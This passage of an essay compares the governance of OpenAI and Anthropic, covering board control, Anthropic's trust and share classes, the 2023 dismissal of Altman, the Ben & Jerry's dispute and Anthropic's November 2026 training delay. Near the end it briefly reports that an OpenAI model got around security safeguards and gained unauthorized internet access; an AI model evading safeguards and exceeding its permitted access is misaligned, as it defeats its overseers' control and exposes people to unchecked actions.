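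The restructuring also made the chief executive harder to dismiss. Shopifreaks' *OpenAI changed its bylaws in 2025* (2026) reports evidence from David Schizer, a Columbia law professor and expert witness for Elon Musk in his lawsuit against OpenAI. Before October 2025, a simple majority of the nonprofit's board could dismiss the chief executive. Dismissal now requires two-thirds of the company's non-employee directors. If there are nine such directors, four can keep a chief executive whom the other five want to dismiss. The Foundation could replace some of the four, but its board and the company's have nearly the same members, so a majority would have to be willing to remove their own colleagues.

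How well OpenAI has kept its promises is harder to judge. In a September review, Not For Private Gain (2026) wrote that OpenAI's first report since the restructuring would soon be due, and set out what the report should contain.

### Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust

Anthropic set up its Trust in 2023 and gave it the right to elect directors, with the number rising in stages. *Anthropic's corporate structure* (loops, 2026), a pseudonymous analysis of the charter before the listing, describes a board of seven. The Trust elected four directors, holders of common stock elected two (chief executive Dario Amodei and his sister Daniela Amodei, the president), and investors with preferred stock elected one. The chief executive broke ties unless he had a conflict of interest. This mattered when one of the Trust's seats was vacant, as in October 2026, because the board could then split three to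 three.

The trustees serve one-year terms and choose their own successors. Kahn (2026), in *Anthropic adds Harvard astrophysicist Chris Stubbs to the trust*, names the four in office that month, with a fifth seat empty:

- Neil Buddy Shah, the chair, who runs the Clinton Health Access Initiative
- Richard Fontaine, who runs the Center for a New American Security, a think tank
- Ben Bernanke, a former chair of the Federal Reserve
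- Christopher Stubbs, a Harvard astrophysicist

Trustees hold no stock in Anthropic, as the company stated when Bernanke joined (Anthropic, 2026), so a higher share price does not make them richer. They may still have reasons to please the company's managers. Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar, a former California Supreme Court justice, left the Trust in August 2026 to become an Anthropic executive. Nothing suggests that the prospect of the job affected his conduct as a trustee, but a rule against such moves would remove the doubt. The blogger Mowshowitz (2026) writes in *Anthropic Files Its S-1* that the Trust looks like a good governance body but not an AI safety body. The four trustees' careers, in health, national security, economics and physics, support this view.

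Accounts differ on whether the Trust can do more than elect directors. Bilanz's *Wer bei Anthropic vor dem Börsengang wirklich mitbestimmt* (2026), a German version of a *Wall Street Journal* article, says the Trust can block major decisions. In the charter, loops found a right to advance notice of certain actions, such as transferring a sufficiently capable model to someone else, and inferred that the Trust would have to rely on its directors to stop them. If so, the trustees depend on directors who can disagree with them and who owe their duties to the company.

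Anthropic's directors have the ordinary duties of public benefit corporation (PBC) directors. The public benefit named in the company's charter is to develop and maintain advanced AI responsibly, for humanity's long-term good. OpenAI's directors have a stricter duty on safety, but Anthropic more clearly separates its directors from the people who choose most of them.

### Anthropic's five classes of stock

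Anthropic's stock market listing in November 2026 gave special powers to a second group, made up of seven of its founders. Anthropic's *Amendment No. 3 to Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), filed two days before trading was due to begin, describes five classes of common stock.

| Class | Who holds it | Votes | Economic rights |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | The public, founders and other investors | One per share, 49.9% of the general vote in total | Yes |
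| E | Employees other than the founders | Only on certain limited matters | No |
| F | A company owned by seven founders (one share) | 50.1% of the general vote | No |
| N | Mainly business partners, including Amazon and Google | None, unless the law requires a vote | Yes |
| T | The Trust (one share) | Elects and removes a majority of the board | No |

Anthropic's founders keep their votes as they sell their shares, unlike founders at most dual-class companies, who gradually lose them. Lichtenberg reports that each founder owns about 240 million Class A shares. Together the seven own roughly 10% of the company, judging by Anthropic's statement that 846.8 million shares are about 5%. Each has pledged to give away 80% of their stock, and they could give away 98% without losing their say over the Class F vote. They would then own about 0.2% of the company and still control 50.1% of the general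 vote. Issuing new stock does not dilute this control either, but a founder who leaves the group loses it. Dina (2026) points out in *Ben Mann is missing from the seven founders who will control Anthropic* that Ben Mann, whom Anthropic still calls a cofounder, was never part of the group.

Investors bought Anthropic's stock despite its weak voting rights. The company had planned to offer 825 million shares at $70 to $78 each, but ended up offering 1.127 billion at $83, worth about $93.5 billion (Anthropic, 2026). This fits Bainbridge's observation that investors accept weak voting rights, though nobody could buy Anthropic stock with stronger voting rights.

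Large business partners can influence Anthropic in other ways. Rijo (2026), in *Anthropic IPO exhibits show 9% interest on Broadcom's $42bn chip notes*, describes contracts under which suppliers of computing power also lend Anthropic money or buy its stock. Google can make $30 billion of its funding depend on revenue targets. Google's Class N shares have no general vote, but the board might put this funding at risk if it delayed a product for safety.

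### Who wins a vote at Anthropic

If every Class A shareholder except the founders voted against them at an annual meeting, the public would still win none of the seven board seats. The Trust elects four directors separately, without a public vote. In the election for the other three, the founders' single Class F share carries 50.1% of the vote, and all the Class A shares together carry 49.9%.

The founders cannot win the other four seats this way either. If the Trust's four directors agree, they can outvote the remaining three and dismiss the chief executive. Both the Trust's directors and the founders can generally block a change to the charter. The board must propose the change, so the Trust's directors can refuse, and stockholders must approve it, so the founders can vote it down.

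If most of the founders cannot agree, the Class F share's votes split in the same proportion as the Class A votes. If Class A votes split 60% to 40%, for example, the Class F votes do too, and the public's choice wins. Such a disagreement would give public shareholders three seats on the board, but not a majority.

The Class F share lapses once the number of founders in the group, originally seven, has stayed below three for 90 days. Class A holders then elect the three directors whom the Trust does not choose. KSL's *Who controls powerful AI?*, a Reuters report, adds that the board will then become staggered. If each of the three groups of directors includes one seat elected by Class A holders, a bidder who bought every Class A share would need three annual meetings to fill all three seats. The Trust would still choose the majority of the board. Mowshowitz therefore expects the founders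 to run Anthropic for as long as enough of them stay, and the Trust to run it afterwards.

The registration statement says that the Trust "generally" has the authority to elect and remove its directors, which leaves room for exceptions. By Mowshowitz's reading of the filing, the founders can overrule the Trust, but only if employees join them. Public shareholders would have no say. Employees may know more than anyone outside the company about whether a product is safe, but many own its stock. They also have a reason to stay, since anyone who joins a competitor loses their Class E stock, according to Rijo.

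The listing makes it easier for public shareholders to sue. A suit over the balancing duty requires plaintiffs to hold at least $2 million in stock, or about 24,100 shares at $83 each. But such suits are hard to win, so the right to sue is a poor substitute for a vote.

### Can stockholders end the Trust?

Before the listing, critics worried about a different problem, a failsafe in the Trust's original terms that let a large enough majority of stockholders change or end the Trust without the trustees' consent. *Maybe Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust is powerless*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, argued that Anthropic had not shown that the Trust could do anything stockholders disliked. Gioino (2026), in *Anthropic is about to sell a safety mission Wall Street can veto*, reported a similar criticism from Harvard Law School in June 2026.

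Anthropic did not publish the majorities required to change the Trust, but *Anthropic's Certificate of Incorporation* reports them from a copy of the charter obtained from the State of Delaware. According to Longterm Wiki, a reference site, stockholders with 75% of the votes could at first change the Trust, and the threshold later rose to 85%. The site dates the increase to November 2024, though the charter's wording suggests it came a year later. A second route required 75% of the founders' voting common stock as well as votes from other holders.

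Morley, Berger and Simmerman, who helped design the Trust, defend the failsafe by arguing that the Trust is an experiment and that somebody must be able to correct it if it works badly. They also argue that stockholders should need larger majorities as the Trust gains power, because the company will have learned more by then and the stakes will be higher. They were working for Anthropic, but the rise in the required majority from 75% to 85% matches their account.

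The Trust retains some power even though stockholders with 85% of the votes could end it. Anyone with more than 15% could block them, and the Trust's directors could delay a product or dismiss the chief executive before stockholders had organized a vote. But the threshold protects the Trust least when it most needs protection, because a decision that cost every investor a great deal of money would give them all the same reason to end the Trust. The trustees know this, so the threat could restrain them even if nobody ever called a vote.

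It is uncertain whether the failsafe survived the listing. In the charter of September 2026, loops found no clause that let stockholders override the Trust. Converting the Trust's share into ordinary stock required the Trust's consent and large majorities of several other classes. Any remaining failsafe would therefore have to be in the separate trust agreement. Reuters reports that Anthropic has planned for the possibility that the Class T stock ceases to exist, and that directors would still have to follow the company's public benefit provisions if it did. Reuters does not say who could bring this about.

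If stockholders can still end the Trust, the new share classes may have changed who benefits. If the failsafe requires 85% of the general vote, other stockholders could not use it without the founders, who hold 50.1% of that vote. The founders, rather than Wall Street, would then control the failsafe, and if the Trust's seats passed to the general vote, they would elect the entire board. If the failsafe counts only Class A votes, investors could still threaten the Trust, and the critics' objection would stand.

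### The four questions compared

Meta is a useful comparison because its founder, Mark Zuckerberg, controls it through shares that carry ten votes each. The ordinary company in the table has one class of stock and no staggered board.

| | Ordinary listed company | Meta | OpenAI | Anthropic |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Who elects directors? | Shareholders | Shareholders, with Zuckerberg holding a majority of votes | The Foundation appoints all of them | The Trust elects a majority, and the founders' votes decide the rest |
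| Who can remove them? | A majority of shareholder votes | Zuckerberg, through his majority | The Foundation, or two-thirds of other votes for up to a third of the board in a year | The Trust for its own directors, and the founders' votes for the rest. Founders and employees together can reportedly overrule the Trust |
| Who can change the rules? | The board and a majority of shareholder votes | The board and Zuckerberg | The board and stockholders, but the Foundation can protect its own rights | The board and the founders, with separate protection for the Trust. A stockholder failsafe may remain |
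| What duty do directors owe? | Loyalty and care toward the company and its stockholders | The same | The mission alone on safety and security, and PBC balancing on other matters | PBC balancing on all matters |

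## What happened when mission and investors collided

Most critics of mission guardians expect them to do too little. Roberto Tallarita argued in the *Harvard Business Review* in 2023 that AI companies need so much cash that even creative governance structures "will struggle to tame the profit motive". "Amoral Drift in AI Corporate Governance", a 2025 note in the *Harvard Law Review*, predicts that employees paid partly in equity will care more about profit than about the mission, and concludes that a drift toward profit may be inevitable. Other scholars add that founders and large business partners can also push the company toward profit, because it cannot easily do without them.

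Fried and Reiter accept this danger but argue that guardians may also do too much. Guardians who answer to nobody and pursue a goal that can't be measured may take drastic action that harms investors and sets back the mission. Fried and Reiter call this "Ben & Jerry's risk", after the ice cream company where they say it first happened, and argue that it happened again at OpenAI in 2023. Fried worked as an expert witness in a related arbitration, which is a reason to check their account carefully.

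### Five days at OpenAI

On the morning of Friday, November 17, 2023, OpenAI's nonprofit board had six members:

- Sam Altman, the chief executive
- Greg Brockman, the chair and a cofounder
- Ilya Sutskever, the chief scientist
- Adam D'Angelo, a former Facebook executive
- Tasha McCauley, a management scientist at the RAND Corporation, a research organization
- Helen Toner, an AI researcher at Georgetown University

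At noon Sutskever, D'Angelo, McCauley and Toner told Altman on a video call that he was no longer chief executive or a director. Brockman was not on the call and resigned in protest soon afterwards. The board said publicly that Altman "was not consistently candid in his communications with the board". It made Mira Murati, the chief technology officer, interim chief executive. Microsoft owned 49% of OpenAI's for-profit subsidiary and had committed up to $13 billion to it, but learned of the dismissal only minutes in advance.

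Microsoft said publicly that it would keep working with OpenAI while privately pressing for Altman's return. Thrive Capital and other investors also pressed for his return. OpenAI's senior managers negotiated with the directors, and Jason Kwon, the chief strategy officer, told the directors that their duty could not be to let the company die. According to Fried and Reiter, one director answered that "the destruction of the company could be consistent with the board's mission".

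On Sunday the board replaced Murati with Emmett Shear, a former chief executive of the streaming site Twitch, and told employees that dismissing Altman was the only way to defend the mission. Microsoft responded by announcing that Altman, Brockman and some of their colleagues would join it to lead a new AI research team. On Monday about 700 of OpenAI's 770 employees said in a letter that they would leave for Microsoft unless the board resigned and Altman returned. Murati and Sutskever both signed it, and Sutskever said publicly that he regretted his part in the dismissal.

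The board gave in on Wednesday, November 22. Altman returned as chief executive, though he did not rejoin the board until the following March. Sutskever, McCauley and Toner left the board. D'Angelo stayed, and Bret Taylor and Larry Summers joined him. Microsoft gained the right to send an observer to board meetings.

The directors had a very strong legal position. Four votes out of six were enough to dismiss Altman, investors could not replace the directors, and every investor had received a written warning to think of the money "in the spirit of a donation". No court or shareholder meeting reversed the decision. But the directors could not make employees stay, and OpenAI depended on Microsoft for money and computing power. Microsoft's offer made the employees' threat believable, because they could move together, keep their boss and continue their work on Microsoft's computers. If 91% of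 the staff had left, the board would have kept full legal control of a company with too few people to continue its work.

The crisis therefore partly fits both predictions. The directors took a drastic step that put investors' money at risk, as Fried and Reiter fear. They then lost to a founder, a business partner, investors and employees with a stake in the company, the same people the other critics expect to wear guardians down.

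### Why the board dismissed Altman

News reports at the time described a conflict over safety. Some directors reportedly thought Altman was turning research into products too quickly and telling them too little about it. Altman had also reportedly clashed with Toner over a research paper that criticized OpenAI's approach to safety and praised Anthropic's.

A later outside review, however, found that a breakdown in trust, rather than concern about AI safety, led to the dismissal (Stokel-Walker, 2026, *As Anthropic Goes Public*). OpenAI published this finding itself when it announced that Altman and Brockman would continue to lead the company.

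The former directors also describe dishonesty. The board reportedly learned of ChatGPT's release only after it happened. Gioino reports that in 2026 former directors testified under oath, in Elon Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI, that Altman had misled them. The jury ruled against Musk on May 18, but the verdict does not settle whether the board was right about Altman, because the dispute grew out of Musk's claim that Altman and Brockman had broken an agreement made when they founded OpenAI.

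In all these accounts, the directors no longer trusted Altman. The accounts don't establish whether he misled them, how much personal friction mattered, or whether worries about safety added to the distrust. Trust and safety are hard to separate because a part-time board relies on its chief executive to tell it what the company is building and how risky it is. The former directors also have an interest in defending their decision, as do OpenAI's present leaders in defending the review's finding.

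An ordinary board might also dismiss a chief executive it believed to be dishonest. If that was the only reason, the dismissal is poor evidence about mission guardians. The directors' mission had a clearer effect on what they did next. A board chosen by investors would be very unlikely to have argued that destroying the company might be acceptable, and would probably have backed down sooner.

Toner and McCauley argued in *The Economist* in May 2024 that AI companies must not govern themselves. They had held the strongest legal powers that any AI company had given the guardians of its mission, and they no longer thought such powers were enough.

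### Ben & Jerry's against Unilever

Unilever, the consumer goods company, bought Ben & Jerry's in 2000 and agreed to let an independent board keep some control of it. Nine of the eleven directors chose their colleagues and successors, and Unilever could not remove them. The board was responsible for the company's social mission and the integrity of its brand. Unilever appointed the chief executive and controlled finances and operations.

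For two decades the two sides kept their disputes private. In 2008 the chief executive proposed closing a factory in Waterbury, Vermont, and the directors objected that this would devastate the local economy. According to the directors, Unilever then agreed to keep it open. If so, the arrangement worked as intended, with the owner giving up some profit for the mission.

The open conflict began in July 2021, when the directors announced that Ben & Jerry's would not renew the license of Avi Zinger, who made and sold its ice cream in Israel, after it expired at the end of 2022. They objected to sales in Israeli settlements beyond the country's 1967 borders. Under Israeli law, Zinger could not refuse to sell there while selling elsewhere in Israel. Unilever opposed the decision. At least six American states ordered their pension funds to sell Unilever securities, and Zinger sued.

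In June 2022 Unilever settled with Zinger by giving him permanent rights to sell the ice cream in Israel and the settlements under its Hebrew and Arabic names. The directors sued Unilever, settled, and sued again in 2024. In 2025 Unilever spun off its ice cream brands as The Magnum Ice Cream Company. The new owner introduced a nine-year term limit that forced out the board's chair, Anuradha Mittal, and two other directors. The remaining independent directors resigned rather than sign its code of conduct. In early 2026 they and Mittal asked a court to let them challenge these changes.

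### Did the guardians defeat their own missions?

Unilever's investors lost money during the dispute, but it is hard to say how much of the loss the directors caused. Gioino reports that Unilever's shares fell 8% in the first week and that its market value dropped by $20 billion to $26 billion over the following months. But Unilever also published disappointing results in the week of the announcement, and its unpopular bid for the consumer health business of the drug company GSK failed in January 2022. Fried and Reiter also mention the resignation of Unilever's chief executive, but the headline of the Reuters report they cite links it to the GSK bid and the arrival of an activist investor.

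OpenAI's investors faced a larger danger but suffered less. They could have lost almost everything if the staff had left, though Microsoft would have gained a research team. But they kept their investments, and OpenAI has since become many times more valuable.

The evidence that guardians defeated their own missions is also mixed. At Ben & Jerry's, the directors did achieve the opposite of what they wanted in Israel, because Zinger exchanged a license they could decline to renew for a permanent right. But their first lawsuit also won concessions from Unilever, which agreed to give $5 million to human rights and humanitarian groups and later promised $2 million a year for at least ten years to buy almonds from Palestinian farmers or otherwise help them. The value of these concessions is disputed. Unilever rejected the groups Mittal chose, an arbitrator found its first refusal reasonable, and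 the directors say it broke its almond promise.

Fried and Reiter also argue that a boycott had nothing to do with the company's historical mission, which covered matters such as sustainable farming and which the merger agreement required the directors to follow. If they are right, Ben & Jerry's also shows a different danger, that guardians nobody can remove may replace the mission they were given with one they prefer.

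At OpenAI, Altman stayed while three of the directors who had dismissed him left. Sutskever and Murati later left to start competing companies. Fried and Reiter conclude that OpenAI may have become less safe as a result. But if the board had never dismissed Altman, he would also have remained chief executive, and Sutskever and Murati might have left anyway. Both had signed the letter demanding his return, so it is far from clear that his return drove them out.

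Some of the damage is easier to trace. The three directors lost their seats and any chance to influence later decisions, and every future board knows that the staff defeated this one.

Two cases are too few to show how often such arrangements fail. If each had only a one-in-three chance of ending in a public breakdown, both would still break down one time in nine. Fried and Reiter do not claim that guardians always fail, and they say they do not know whether OpenAI's guardians are good for society. Their cases better support a narrower claim, that legally secure guardians can start a fight they lack the practical power to win. Neither Unilever nor Microsoft needed the votes to remove a board, because Unilever controlled its subsidiary's managers and could transfer the Israeli business, and Microsoft could offer jobs to OpenAI's staff.

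A board that has learned this lesson may become timid. Fried and Reiter themselves doubt that OpenAI's current guardians will do anything drastic soon, partly because engineers could take an abandoned project to another company. They expect the risk of drastic action to grow over decades, as new directors take over and circumstances change. Their forecast for OpenAI over the next few years is therefore close to that of the critics who expect guardians to do too little.

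### The Trust's record at Anthropic

The public knows little about what Anthropic's Trust has done beyond choosing people. Of its first five trustees, only Neil Buddy Shah was still serving in October 2026. Fried and Reiter list four directors the Trust had appointed by April 2026: Reed Hastings, a cofounder of Netflix; Jay Kreps, a software entrepreneur; Vas Narasimhan, the head of the drug company Novartis; and Daniela Amodei, Anthropic's president. In the later charter analysis, loops instead places Amodei in a seat elected by common stockholders. If the Trust did appoint her, it gave a senior manager one of the seats meant for overseeing management.

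Fried told Gioino in June 2026 that Anthropic's arrangement had not yet been tested. The Trust is still not publicly known to have removed a director or stopped a product. The trustees may have influenced decisions in private, as Ben & Jerry's directors did for twenty years, but outsiders cannot tell whether they have.

The guardians seem to have done too little about one earlier decision. In February 2026 Anthropic weakened its policy of pausing work on potentially dangerous models. It said it would no longer pause if a competitor had released a model that was as good or better. Fried and Reiter attribute the change to competition. A pause by one company may achieve little once a rival's model is available, so the change didn't necessarily betray the mission. But the Trust had an obvious occasion to explain its view, and no such explanation is publicly known.

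### Anthropic's delay in November 2026

Anthropic's shares began trading on November 19, 2026. Eleven days later, its chief executive, Dario Amodei, announced in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026) that the company had postponed pretraining, the first and largest stage of training, for its next model. The company also paused the general release of new frontier models until its filters against misuse improved.

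The training delay will last at least six weeks, and longer if Anthropic is not satisfied with its progress by January, according to *Anthropic hits pause on the release of its next AI model* (Nolan, 2026). The company wants the time to make the model harder to steal and to improve its alignment, meaning how well it follows human intentions and values. *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns* (Ortutay, 2026) reports that Amodei said no particular incident led to the decision.

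It is unclear who made the decision. Nolan attributes it to the company, says Amodei announced it, and mentions no board vote or action by the Trust. Anthropic's prospectus does not settle this either. Stokel-Walker found it unclear who has the final say over releasing a powerful but potentially dangerous model, and a law professor he interviewed had seen no explicit requirement to leave such decisions to the board.

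Anthropic has not published an estimate of the cost. The company gives up at least six weeks of its lead and is moving more than 100 employees, including several senior leaders, from building models to safety and security work. It had already moved dozens of others. Amodei writes that Anthropic has often given up revenue or much of its commercial lead for its mission. Mowshowitz (2026) replies in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* that the company sometimes does the right thing to its own detriment, sometimes does not, and sometimes has little choice.

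Investors did not seem to mind the delay. Anthropic's shares rose about 7% when the market opened after the announcement. This is weak evidence that investors welcomed the delay, because traders may have been reacting to weekend rumors that Anthropic had found a way to defeat encryption. Still, a fall in the share price would have been the first sign of a conflict between investors and the mission, and there was none. The delay therefore could not test whether the Trust would stand up to investors, or whether investors would try to use any remaining failsafe against it.

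There is better evidence that the founders simply wanted to slow down. Amodei had already argued for this in September, before the listing, in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026). He also said at the Council on Foreign Relations that Anthropic had held back the first version of Claude for roughly six months because it was unsure how safe the model was. Anthropic released that version in March 2023, three months before it set up the Trust, so its founders were willing to delay a product before any guardians existed.

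Outside pressure may have contributed too. On the day of the listing, more than 100 protesters gathered at Anthropic's headquarters to demand a ban on using AI models to build more capable successors. Anthropic's response was modest. It will wait 14 days before using a new frontier model in research on its successors, while Amodei proposes a wait of perhaps 60 to 90 days for the whole industry. Anthropic's own wait may be shorter because a company that waits alone loses ground to rivals, which the Trust cannot control.

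OpenAI also delayed training its most powerful models in September 2026, after one of them got around security safeguards and gained unauthorized access to the internet, as Lotz reports in *Anthropic CEO delays model training, urges AI guardrails* (2026). Two companies with different structures made similar decisions within three months, which makes it less likely that Anthropic's structure caused its decision.

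The structure may still have made the decision easier, because the founders control the general vote and Amodei did not have to fear that public shareholders would replace him for delaying a model. The same control would protect a careless founder from shareholders just as well, and only the Trust's directors could then stop a release.
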